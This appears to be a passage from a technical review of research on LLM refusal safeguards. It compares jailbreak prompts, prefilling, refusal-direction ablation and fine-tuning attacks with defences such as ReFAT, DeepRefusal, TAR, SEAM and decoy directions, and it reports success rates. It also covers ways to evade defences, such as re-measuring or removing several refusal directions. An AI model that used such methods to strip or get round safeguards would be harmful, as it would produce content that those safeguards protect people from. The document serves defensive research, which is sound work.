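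They then kept the jailbreak prompts but reset the signal to its average for undisguised harmful requests, and all four attacks largely stopped working. This is better evidence than the geometry, because the reset would have changed little if the prompts had not lowered the signal. It shows that the attacks depended on a low signal, though they may have changed other things as well.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) strengthens the case with a random control. It studied an attack that scrambles the word order of the request. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the attack succeeded 82% of the time and cut the refusal signal by 96.4%. Restoring the signal lowered the success rate to 0%, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%.

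None of these models had a defence against losing the refusal signal, so lowering it was probably the easiest way to attack them. A prompt that succeeds against a model with such a defence may work differently.

### The prediction

A toy model makes the prediction precise. Let $c(x)$ stand for everything else in the activations that marks a request as harmful, and suppose that the model refuses when

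$$a\,s(x)+b\,c(x)>\tau .$$

If ordinary safety training leaves $b$ small, any attack that pushes $s$ towards zero will succeed, whether through the prompt or the weights. Suppose that a developer deletes the signal during training and still trains the model to refuse harmful requests. With $s=0$, the model can learn to refuse them by raising $b$ until $b\,c(x)$ exceeds $\tau$. It could also lower $\tau$ and refuse everything, so the developer mixes in harmless requests that it must answer. The resulting model should refuse under ablation, and also under any prompt that lowers $s$ and leaves $c$ unchanged.

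A model might learn to withstand adversarial prompts and still fail when the refusal signal is removed, because prompts usually weaken the signal without deleting it. Yu and colleagues' results for their comparison methods are consistent with this. One of these methods, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the embeddings during training. It reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma-7B from 61.4% to 14.9%, but ablation still succeeded 64.4% of the time.

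### Training a model to refuse without the signal

Yu and colleagues built the prediction into a defence called refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. On each harmful request, they deleted the signal with probability $p$. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$, the training minimises

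$$-p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\,s=0)\big]-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The direction moves as the weights change, so they recomputed it every four training steps.

Subtracting the refusal direction takes little compute because it replaces the search for a damaging prompt. Yu and colleagues justify the substitution by showing that subtracting the refusal direction taken from late layers does close to the worst possible damage. They compared it with 99 random directions per request, which is a lenient test because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions will rarely have much to do with refusal.

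Their attack success rates, in percent before and after ReFAT, fell at both levels:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Handwritten prompts | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1 → 13.3 | 29.9 → 11.5 | 7.1 → 5.5 | 53.3 → 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5 → 16.6 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 72.9 → 6.5 | 85.6 → 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 61.4 → 11.6 | 38.4 → 8.8 | 26.2 → 9.9 | 92.8 → 18.8 |

Some of the improvement comes from the additional refusal training alone. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-7B on the same data without deleting the signal, handwritten prompts succeeded 9.9% of the time, the same rate as with ReFAT, but GCG still succeeded 54.7% of the time. The evidence for transfer therefore comes mainly from GCG and PAIR. Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce ReFAT's results and found no official implementation.

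*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a related defence, DeepRefusal, which trains directly against both ablation and prefilling. It adds random deletion of the signal, choosing each layer with probability one half and then each token position in that layer with the same probability. It also starts some training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and trains the model to switch to a refusal.

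Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B with each of these ingredients separately, which is the cleanest test of the prediction. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Training | Request disguised as code | GCG | Prefilling | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 87.1 | 24.0 | 86.8 | 92.5 |
| Refusal training | 58.8 | 62.0 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 46.7 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
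| Refusal training with the signal deleted | 5.2 | 50.0 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Deleting the signal protected the model completely against ablation and almost completely against requests disguised as code, which it had not seen in training. It gave no protection against prefilling. GCG still succeeded on 50% of requests, the same rate as after training on harmful openings alone. Only combining the two methods lowered that rate, to 2%. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model start with an agreeable opening, which may be why the model also had to learn to recover from one. Xie and colleagues ran GCG on only 100 requests, so the 95% interval around 50% runs from about 40% to 60%. Even so, transfer from ablation to GCG is much weaker here than in the ReFAT results.

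When Xie and colleagues lowered both deletion probabilities from 0.5 to 0.3, requests disguised as code succeeded 0.8% of the time and ablation 73.5%. Protecting against these prompts evidently needs less training than protecting against a complete loss of the signal. Raising the probabilities to 1 kept both attacks' success rates below 1% but increased over-refusal from 28.5% to 49.5%.

Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), from Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, simulates the weight edit itself. At each training step, it applies the most damaging single-layer edit to a copy of the model. It then adjusts the original weights to reduce

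$$-\gamma_1\log\big(\ell(\tilde\theta;y^-)+\varepsilon\big)+\gamma_2\,\ell(\theta;y^+),$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the edited weights, $\ell$ is the model's error in predicting a text, $y^-$ is harmful text and $y^+$ is acceptable text. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the balance, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. The first term makes harmful text less likely after the edit, so ART discourages harmful answers without teaching the edited model to refuse.

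Kuo and colleagues say that ART reduces the success of ablation, prefilling and the two combined by 10 to 20%. In their detailed results for Gemma-3-1B, the reductions range more widely, from 3 to 44 percentage points, depending on the attack and on whether they added ART to an existing defence. On its own, ART cut the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, of prefilling from 20% to 5%, and of the combined attack from 96% to 67%. These tests are strict, since an attack on a request counts as successful if any of the edits they tried worked. ART also raised over-refusal from 0% to 11%.

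ART does not train the model on harmful openings, so the fall in the success rate of prefilling attacks is slight evidence that robustness to weight edits carries over to adversarial prompts. It is weaker evidence for a shared refusal mechanism, because the rate of harmful replies without any attack also fell, from 6% to 0%, and ART makes harmful text less likely however the reply begins. The main experiments include no semantic jailbreaks or optimised suffixes.

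### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that refusal depends on one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they found cones in which every direction can control refusal. Such a cone contains all combinations of a few basic directions with non-negative weights. Attackers can exploit this by removing several directions. Brugere and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that defeats RR, the rerouting defence, on a model that had withstood the removal of one direction.

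Coalson and Hong reply that having several directions does not make ordinary models safer. In four models, removing one direction was enough to disable refusal. They call this design "fail-open", meaning that the model complies when one part fails. If they are right, the basic claim still holds for models without a special defence, because prompts and edits can both succeed by weakening the same direction.

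The number of directions matters more once a developer has trained against one of them. Brugere and colleagues object that ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART leave harmful and harmless prompts easy to tell apart in the activations, so an attacker can measure a new direction in the defended model and remove that one. In Llama-2-7B defended with DeepRefusal, removing the direction measured before training succeeded 0% of the time, but removing one measured afterwards succeeded 36.9% of the time. Coalson and Hong retested DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B. Removing a direction succeeded 16% of the time when it was calculated as the usual difference of average activations, and 37.5% when it was found by optimisation. Xie and colleagues had reported 0.2%.

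Coalson and Hong's own defence, Fail-Closed Alignment, aims to give the model several independent ways to refuse. Training runs in rounds. In round $k$ they find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, add it to those from earlier rounds and delete the whole set:

$$h'=h-Q_kQ_k^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that together span the $k$ directions. They train the model to refuse harmful requests in this state, and to stay close to its original answers on harmless ones. Each round should force it to build a new route, because every known route is blocked. They ran ten rounds and kept the version that did best on a separate set of prompts.

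The table shows average success rates in percent, before and after, for six prompt attacks and for two ways of finding the direction to remove.

| Model | Prompt attacks | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2 → 1.0 | 65.0 → 0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9 → 0.5 | 92.5 → 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9 → 1.1 | 92.0 → 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5 → 4.6 | 52.0 → 0.0 |

Of the four defences built on the prediction, this one has the best results at both levels, and it didn't need training on jailbreak prompts or harmful openings. It also kept over-refusal fairly low. Across five models, the defended versions answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 70.5 to 77.8% for the other defences Coalson and Hong tested.

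However, resistance to prompt attacks did not depend on resistance to ablation. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model while an adversary perturbs its activations. Across five models, the six prompt attacks succeeded an average of 2.1% of the time against LAT and 1.6% against Fail-Closed Alignment, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on the four models in the table, ablation succeeded 22.4% of the time against LAT and 2.5% against Fail-Closed Alignment.

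Prefilling was more effective against the defended Llama-3-8B, succeeding 83.5 to 87.5% of the time, but it rarely worked on the two Gemma models or on Qwen2.5-14B. The Llama-3-8B rate is close to the 83.7% that Xie and colleagues measured after deleting the signal from the same model without training on harmful openings. Both results suggest that a model can learn to start refusing in a new way without learning to stop once it has begun to comply.

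Coalson and Hong tested whether the new routes were independent. When they removed all ten directions from the defended Llama-3-8B, attack success rose from 0% to only 1%. In a version trained by deleting only the latest direction in each round, it rose to 97%. Prompt attacks weakened the first five directions by 10 to 58%, but no attack switched off all five. The last five directions hardly responded to any prompt, and Coalson and Hong suspect that refusal had partly moved into forms that no single direction can describe. If so, the signal that ordinary models depend on is a poor guide to how the defended model works, and the next successful jailbreak may not involve that signal.

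### Other refusals and other tampering

Joad and colleagues (2026) report that the refusal direction differs between types of refusal, so any one average direction seems less likely to control them all. Defenders of the view can reply that they need a common direction only for refusals of harmful requests, since those are the ones attackers want to remove. Arditi and colleagues had already cautioned that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does. It might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. A direction measured on a narrow sample of requests may fit other requests badly, and a defence trained on it would then work less well on them.

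The view also covers only some model-level attacks. Leong and colleagues (2024) found distinct mechanisms among fine-tuning attacks, so there is no reason to expect that they all work by deleting the refusal signal. ART's results also suggest that fine-tuning can work differently from ablation. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART lowered ablation's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded 76.8% of the time with ART and 76.6% without it. Fine-tuning can change any weight, including those that carry the replacement route. Xie and colleagues explicitly leave fine-tuning out of scope.

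### Prompts that never raise the signal

In the toy model, training without the signal helps only if the model can still use some other evidence of harm, $c(x)$. A suffix leaves that evidence in place, because chat models process text from left to right and a suffix therefore cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens. It can only change what information later tokens draw from those activations. Ablation is a reasonable stand-in for such an attack because it also deletes the signal and leaves other traces of the request.

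A disguised prompt rewords the request. If the model doesn't recognise the new version as harmful, $s$ is low from the start and $c$ may be low too. Deleting $s$ during training doesn't prepare the model for this, because the training requests are all openly harmful. The view therefore gives reason to expect robustness to transfer to prompts that suppress the refusal signal, but not to prompts that never raise it.

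Yu and colleagues found that GCG could still break ReFAT models with prompts that led them to answer in another language or in heavy slang. They attribute this to having computed the refusal direction from plain English instructions. After DeepRefusal training, removing the earlier refusal direction from Mistral-7B succeeded 0% of the time, prefilling 0.2% and GCG 8%, but requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5% before training.

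On the other three models, the same disguise succeeded at most 0.2% of the time after DeepRefusal training. The type of prompt therefore does not determine whether resistance will transfer, since one model may detect a disguised request that another misses. Xie and colleagues did not report how strongly the disguised requests activated the refusal direction in Mistral-7B before training. That measurement would help show whether the prompts suppressed the refusal signal, which would mean the prediction failed, or never triggered it.

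## The view that the two kinds of robustness are separate

Researchers who treat the two kinds of robustness as separate start from cases in which a disguised request never triggers the refusal signal, so protecting the machinery that acts on the signal does not stop the request. They think resistance to weight edits depends on how well that machinery survives damage, while resistance to adversarial prompts depends largely on how well the model recognises harm. A developer who improves one kind of robustness therefore cannot count on improving the other.

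### Two models that fail in opposite ways

Suppose a model scores how harmful each request looks and refuses any that score 1 or higher. A plain harmful request scores 2.0, but the same request in disguise scores 0.6, so the model answers it.

Model A has two copies of the pathway that turns a high reading into a refusal, and either copy is enough. If an attacker deletes one copy and sends the plain request, the reading of 2.0 triggers the other copy and the model still refuses. But both copies depend on the same reading, so when a disguise lowers it to 0.6, neither copy activates and the model doesn't refuse.

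Model B has only one pathway but a better detector, which gives the disguised request a reading of 1.4, so the model refuses it. If an attacker deletes that pathway, the model answers every request, including the plain one.

The allowed inputs are the plain request and the disguised request, and the model is either left unchanged or has one pathway deleted. If an answer counts as harm 1 and a refusal as harm 0, the two measures defined earlier have the following values.

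| Model | $H_{\text{input}}$ | $H_{\text{model}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| A: two pathways, ordinary detector | 1 | 0 |
| B: one pathway, better detector | 0 | 1 |

Model A is a numerical version of the earlier counterexample to the containment argument. Its resistance to edits depends on the attacker's budget, since an attacker who can delete both pathways defeats it too.

The two kinds of robustness are compatible. A developer could give one model both the spare pathway and the better detector, and it would refuse under the edit, the disguise, or both together, but the developer would have to build both parts. The example proves only that a model can have one kind of robustness without the other. Whether this happens in practice depends on how real models arrive at a refusal.

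### Detection and refusal as separate stages

The example assumes that a model first assesses a request and then acts on the assessment. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, found evidence for such a division in six open chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, which makes one prompt harmful and the other harmless. Some attention heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, shift their attention towards that word when it is the harmful one. The score of head $i$ is

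$$D_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_i(x_{\text{harmful}})-\alpha_i(x_{\text{neutral}})\big],$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention from the last token of the prompt to the word that differs. Chu and colleagues call the heads with the highest scores detection heads.

Other heads, called refusal heads, push the activations towards refusal while the model writes its reply, as do certain neurons, called safety neurons. A neuron processes one token position at a time and cannot compare words, so it depends on information that attention heads have already passed on.

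To test whether detection drives refusal, Chu and colleagues ran each model on both prompts of a pair and swapped only the output of the detection heads. In five of the six models, using the output from the harmless prompt in the harmful run removed 19.5 to 34.6% of the difference in the refusal heads' activity between the two prompts. The reverse swap added 39.4 to 70.6% of it. Since nothing else changed, a common cause earlier in the network cannot explain the effect.

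The exception was Llama-3-8B, where the two figures were only 0.7% and 18.2%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model's route from detection to refusal is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads. The exception is awkward because researchers have tested many defences on Llama-3-8B or closely related models.

On the two-stage account, disguising a harmful prompt misleads the model's detection of harm, while refusal ablation leaves detection intact and disables the refusal that would normally follow. An experiment by Kuo and colleagues fits the claim about ablation. They removed the refusal direction from one layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and examined the activations in a later layer. Before the model began its reply, harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups. The activations for successfully attacked prompts moved towards the harmless group only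 while the model was writing its answer.

Other findings make the match between stages and levels of attack less clear. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the template markers that follow. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal directly without fully reversing the model's assessment that the request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) finds that the gap between the harmfulness and refusal directions is widest in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and hypothesizes that some jailbreaks exploit it. Prefilling seems to work this way too. In the experiments of *J-Anchor* (2026), refusal weakened faster than recognition of harm as the attacker supplied more of the reply.

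Edits can also damage detection. When Chu and colleagues switched off up to 5% of attention heads, starting with the strongest detection heads, the activity of the refusal heads fell steeply. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made little difference.

So prompts can attack refusal and edits can attack detection. When a prompt suppresses only refusal and leaves detection intact, the shared-mechanism view explains well why one defence might stop both that prompt and an ablation. The case for separation is stronger for semantic jailbreaks that keep the model from recognising the harm, because a spare refusal pathway isn't triggered by harm the model hasn't detected.

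### How far a stronger refusal stage helps against prompts

The two stages can also partly compensate for one another, which a strict version of the separate view would not predict. Chu and colleagues doubled the output weights of the top 3% of detection heads, of refusal heads, or of both. They attacked the models with GCG suffixes and ADV-LLM, a method that tunes a language model to write jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates in percent, written as GCG/ADV-LLM.

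| Heads strengthened | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 / 86 | 45 / 90 | 73 / 97 |
| Detection | 3 / 63 | 32 / 21 | 48 / 96 |
| Refusal | 8 / 46 | 25 / 43 | 54 / 96 |
| Both | 1 / 11 | 13 / 8 | 44 / 88 |

Strengthening only the refusal heads made all of these attacks less successful, although the effect was very small for ADV-LLM on Qwen2.5-7B. In the worked example, amplifying the refusal stage is like lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5. The model now refuses the disguised request, which has a reading of 0.6, even though the detector has not improved.

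Lowering the threshold also makes the model refuse harmless requests with readings between 0.5 and 1. Chu and colleagues saw signs of this when they made the best combination for each model permanent and tried 1,000 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Over-refusal rose in five of the six models, with the largest increase in Mistral-7B, from 31.6% to 48.3%. It fell from 69.4% to 64.2% in Llama-2-7B, so the edits did more than lower a threshold.

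These experiments show that strengthening the refusal stage can improve robustness to prompts. Chu and colleagues attacked the strengthened models only with prompts, so the experiments don't test whether the models also withstand refusal ablation. Doubling the output of a few heads might even make the refusal direction easier to find.

### Defences that obstruct further training

Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards usually begin with a particular way of changing the model and try to make it fail. TAR and SEAM are meant to stop fine-tuning attacks. TAR, the one method that held up under tampering in the experiments of Che and colleagues, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and minimises

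$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(t(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y^0}\big[\ell(\theta;y^0)+\|h_\theta(y^0)-h_{\theta_0}(y^0)\|^2\big].$$

$t$ is a simulated fine-tuning attack, and $t(\theta)$ are the weights it produces. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is large when the attacked model behaves badly, $\ell$ is the error in predicting harmless text $y^0$, and $h_\theta$ and $h_{\theta_0}$ are the activations during and before this training. The two constants $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

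The developer attacks a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next attacked copy will be less harmful. The remaining terms keep the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were. It may not be feasible to trace exactly how a change to the original weights would alter the outcome of a long attack, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights and applies the correction for the attacked copy directly to the original.

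The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues use a loss that favours a refusal over a harmful reply in the attacked copy. For hazardous knowledge, they tried an objective from earlier work that pushes the attacker's prediction error as high as possible. The model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. An objective that makes the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attack from beginning to end.

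Across 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B, the TAR model answered an average of 35.2% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 64.9% for a model trained with RMU and 70.5% for one with no defence. TAR also lowered the score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

Tamirisa and colleagues say that they consider only attackers who fine-tune the model, not those who use jailbreak prompts. They do use jailbreak prompts to measure how well refusals survive fine-tuning, but these prompts come from a fixed set, so the test cannot show how well a prompt designed against the defended model would work.

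SEAM, from Wang and colleagues (2025), tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. As Kuo and colleagues present it, the training minimises

$$-\log \ell(\theta;y^-)+\cos\!\big(g^-,g^0\big)+\lambda\,\ell(\theta;y^+),$$

where $y^-$ is harmful text and $y^+$ is a refusal. The gradients $g^-$ and $g^0$ are the directions in which a change to the weights would raise the error on harmful and harmless text fastest. The first term makes harmful text less likely and the last keeps refusals likely. The middle term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and it is smallest, at −1, when they point in opposite directions.

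A short calculation shows why opposite gradients act as a trap. An attacker who trains on harmful text moves the weights by a small step $-\eta g^-$. The error on harmless text then changes by approximately

$$-\eta\; g^0\!\cdot g^- = -\eta\,\|g^0\|\,\|g^-\|\cos(g^-,g^0).$$

This change is positive when the cosine is −1, so each step that teaches the model harmful text makes it worse at everything else. In an undefended model, where the cosine might be near 1, the same step would make the model better at both harmful text and everything else.

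The trap works only when somebody trains the model, and neither rewriting a request nor removing the refusal direction involves training. SEAM's first term may help a little against any attack, because it makes harmful replies less likely. Apart from that, neither method gives developers a reason to expect protection against adversarial prompts.

### Defences that hide where refusal sits

Refusal ablation works only if the difference in average activations that the attacker measures points along the refusal direction. Two recent defences try to make this measurement inaccurate without retraining the model.

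Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a false signal that the attacker will mistake for refusal. Their method, DDO, takes over a few neurons whose output weights are so small that the model barely depends on them. Each one reads the strength $a$ of the refusal signal and writes a vector in a decoy direction perpendicular to refusal. The length of the vector is proportional to

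$$g(a)=\beta a^2\sigma(\beta a),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With $\beta=1$, a signal of 3 gives 8.6 and a signal of −3 gives 0.4. Harmful prompts therefore produce a large decoy and harmless prompts a small one, and the difference between the two averages points mostly towards the decoy. An attacker who removes that direction deletes the decoy and leaves most of the refusal machinery working.

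Muhamed and colleagues optimise the decoy directions because random ones do not work well enough. At each step, they measure the refusal direction as an attacker would, remove it, and adjust the decoys to minimise the effect of the removal on the model's output. Other terms in the objective preserve refusals of harmful requests and the usual answers to harmless ones. One of these terms applies to the first word of the reply, because the model could otherwise satisfy the rest by agreeing at first and then refusing mid-sentence.

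Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of the refusal machinery the attacker can hit. Suppose that the attacker's measured direction is the sum of a decoy part of length $s$ and a remainder of length $\rho$, and that $\rho_R$ of the remainder lies along refusal. The overlap between the removed direction and refusal is the cosine of the angle between them, and it satisfies

$$\text{overlap}\le\frac{\rho_R}{s-\rho}.$$

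If the refusal remainder is 1, the total remainder is 2 and the decoy strength is 12, the vector's refusal component is 1, because the decoy is perpendicular to refusal and adds nothing to it. The remainder can cancel at most 2 of the decoy, so the whole vector has a length of at least 12 − 2 = 10. The overlap is therefore at most 1/10 = 0.1, and the removed direction is at least 84 degrees from refusal. With a decoy strength of 4, the limit would be 1/(4 − 2) = 0.5 and the protection would be much weaker.

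The full theorem covers attackers who remove several directions at once. It shows that when the decoys have a fixed total strength $B$, protecting against the removal of more directions weakens protection against the removal of one. Spreading $B$ evenly over $k$ directions gives each a strength of $B/\sqrt{k}$. For example, a total of 12 spread over four directions gives each a strength of 6, which raises the limit from 0.1 to 1/(6 − 2) = 0.25.

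The bound assumes that the decoys are exactly perpendicular to everything that causes refusal, but DDO can make them perpendicular only to the direction it measured. The bound also covers only one measurement. An attacker who removes the decoy and measures again gets a different vector, to which the old numbers don't apply.

No term in the bound describes the request that the attacker types, so the theorem doesn't cover jailbreaks at any decoy strength. DDO may still help against some of them for other reasons. In tests, it nearly eliminated GCG's success, but PAIR still succeeded on more than a third of requests. Muhamed and colleagues recommend a separate defence at the input, such as a classifier, against semantic jailbreaks. They also leave fine-tuning out of their threat model.

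AMRA, which Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, proposes, replaces the refusal signal with a code. If a matrix produces output $o$ and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction at that point, the edited matrix produces

$$o'=o+(\hat r^\top o)\,(a-\hat r),$$

where $a$ is a small random vector that Truong calls an alias. The edit takes out the part of the output that points along $\hat r$ and puts in the same amount of $a$. AMRA then adjusts the later matrices so that they respond to the disturbed activations as they did to the original ones. An attacker who compares averages should find only a faint random vector where the refusal direction used to be.

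AMRA's aim leads to a simple argument for separation. Suppose that the edit worked perfectly, so that the new model $M'$ gave exactly the same replies as the old model $M$ to every prompt. Then for any set of rewritten requests $A$,

$$H_{\text{input}}(M',x;A)=H_{\text{input}}(M,x;A).$$

Robustness to adversarial prompts depends only on what a model does with each text, while robustness to weight edits also depends on how the weights are arranged. Many arrangements produce the same behaviour, so a developer can change a model's robustness to weight edits without changing its robustness to prompts. For example, if a developer rearranged the weights to make the refusal direction harder to find but kept the model's behaviour the same, every jailbreak that worked before would still work just as often.

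AMRA left the mathematics score of Llama-3-8B almost unchanged, at 0.69 instead of 0.70, but cut that of Gemma-2-9B from 0.56 to 0.34. Truong measures the benefit with a refusal score, where higher values mean more refusal. After ablation, Gemma-2-9B scored −16.0 without AMRA and −1.3 with it, still far below the unattacked model's 7.1. Llama-3-8B scored 5.7 without AMRA and 7.8 with it, but ablation had only lowered the undefended model's score from 10.0 to 5.7, so the test was not very demanding. Truong reports refusal scores under ablation rather than success rates, which makes the results hard to compare with those of other defences.

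Hiding the refusal direction is useless if the original weights are already public, because the attacker can ignore the protected copy and edit the original. DDO and AMRA therefore suit a developer who is about to release a model's weights for the first time.

### TAR and SEAM against attacks without training

Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against refusal ablation and prefilling with one fixed, agreeable opening, two attacks that involve no training. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests.

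| Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |

Refusal ablation undid most of SEAM's protection and part of TAR's. Prefilling raised the success rate by four percentage points for each defence, compared with seven for the undefended model. If these defences had protected the weights but left the model vulnerable to input-level attacks, one would expect prefilling to do much more damage. The large gap is between fine-tuning, which TAR and SEAM were designed to stop, and ablation, which they were not. Both are model-level attacks, so robustness can fail to carry over even within one level.

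That gap looks narrower in the experiments that tested ART on the same model, at least for SEAM. SEAM only slightly lowered the success rates of the two attacks, from 76.6% to 73.4% for fine-tuning and from 99% to 98% for ablation. TAR lowered them to 50.4% for fine-tuning and 83% for ablation. It helped more against fine-tuning, the attack it was designed for, as we would expect if the two kinds of robustness were separate.

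The comparison between ablation and prefilling is also uneven. Kuo and colleagues counted an ablation as successful if any of 96 edits worked on a request, but allowed only one attempt at prefilling. With a single edit chosen in advance, ablation still succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, about the same as with no attack. TAR's resistance may partly reflect a weaker model, as it did in the tests of Che and colleagues. The TAR model scored 47.4% on the MMLU exam, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for SEAM.

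Prefilling can be more effective than the table suggests. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the same opening raised the success rate against SEAM from 3% to 20%. Another opening might raise it further. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* compares over 20 prefilling strategies, so the result for one plain opening is a poor estimate of the worst that prefilling can do.

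*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, used a stronger input-level attack that combined prefilling with a malicious system message. It applied this attack and, separately, refusal ablation to three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its original training. Harmful replies increased substantially under these attacks, even with safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning.

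Compared with Kuo and colleagues' results, this more directly supports the view that the two kinds of robustness are separate, because one of the attacks changed only text. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* groups both attacks under "training-free tampering" because anyone who runs the model can use them. But the system message and the prefilled opening are changes to the input, and there is no particular reason to expect a defence against fine-tuning to stop them.

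An increase in harmful replies shows that a safeguard is incomplete, but it may still give some protection. In the BeaverTails results, prefilling succeeded 20% of the time without a defence and 6% of the time with SEAM. SEAM's training includes refusals of harmful requests, which alone might explain the difference. To separate the effects of tamper resistance and extra refusal training, an experimenter would need a third model trained on the same refusals without the self-destructive term. The models in both studies have 1 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might detect a malicious system message more reliably, or follow it more capably.

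### Keeping the knowledge out

All these safeguards work on a model that may still contain dangerous information. A developer can instead remove hazardous material from the model's pretraining text. *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a forum post, states that a model will not give out dangerous information if it either lacks the information or always refuses to provide it.

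Missing knowledge protects against more kinds of attack than a hidden or duplicated refusal pathway does. If a model never learned a procedure, neither deleting its refusals nor disguising the request will produce it, so the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering training data made models resistant to fine-tuning but did not stop them from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

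Here the prompt adds a capability, whereas the disguise in Model A brings out something the model could already do, although both cases look like robustness to model changes without robustness to prompts. Filtering should protect against both model changes and prompts that contain no hazardous information, which is an exception to the view that developers must always work on the two kinds of robustness separately. Kuo and colleagues also favour this approach, concluding that truly robust safety for open weights will require defences that remove harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals.

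Whether a safeguard has failed when the model uses supplied information depends on the safeguard's purpose. It has succeeded if it was meant to keep the model from being a source of the knowledge, but if it was meant to keep the model from helping with a harmful project, it has failed whenever the model makes the supplied material more useful.

One can state the difference as a comparison. Let $u_0$ be what an attacker could accomplish with the documents alone, and $u_1$ what the same attacker could accomplish with the documents and the model. The model's contribution is

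$$\Delta=u_1-u_0 .$$

If the attacker pastes in a complete set of instructions and the model repeats them, $\Delta$ is close to zero. If the attacker pastes in several technical papers and the model explains them, combines them and corrects the attacker's mistakes, $\Delta$ may be large. A judge that rates only the harm in the reply may give both cases the same score. An evaluation of filtering therefore needs to record what information the attacker supplied and what the model added.

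Search tools weaken the excuse that the attacker already had the information, because the model can find and read documents the attacker does not know exist. The text still reaches the model through its input, and the weights stay the same, but the safeguard now depends on limiting what the tool can retrieve. A developer who releases the weights cannot impose those limits on other people's computers.

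Filtering also has limits unrelated to prompts. According to the forum post, a filtered model may lose useful abilities and may reacquire the dangerous knowledge. Finer filters could reduce the loss of abilities. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, reports that filtering individual tokens works better than filtering whole documents. But for many kinds of harm, there is little to filter out. Writing a threatening message or a fraudulent email takes only ordinary language skills, which a useful model needs, so the model still has to refuse such requests.

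Refusals can be more or less fragile depending on how the model learned them. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) applied refusal ablation to seven versions of a model with safety measures introduced during pretraining, and to three other open models. Versions that had learned only to refuse were the most fragile. Versions that combined filtered data with rephrased harmful text and tags marking unsafe material were partly robust. This is some evidence that changing what a model learns during pretraining makes its safety less dependent on one removable direction. However, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* lists SafeLM-1.7B, which also had safety pretraining, among the models that remained vulnerable.

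## Whether measured resistance survives attackers who adapt or combine methods

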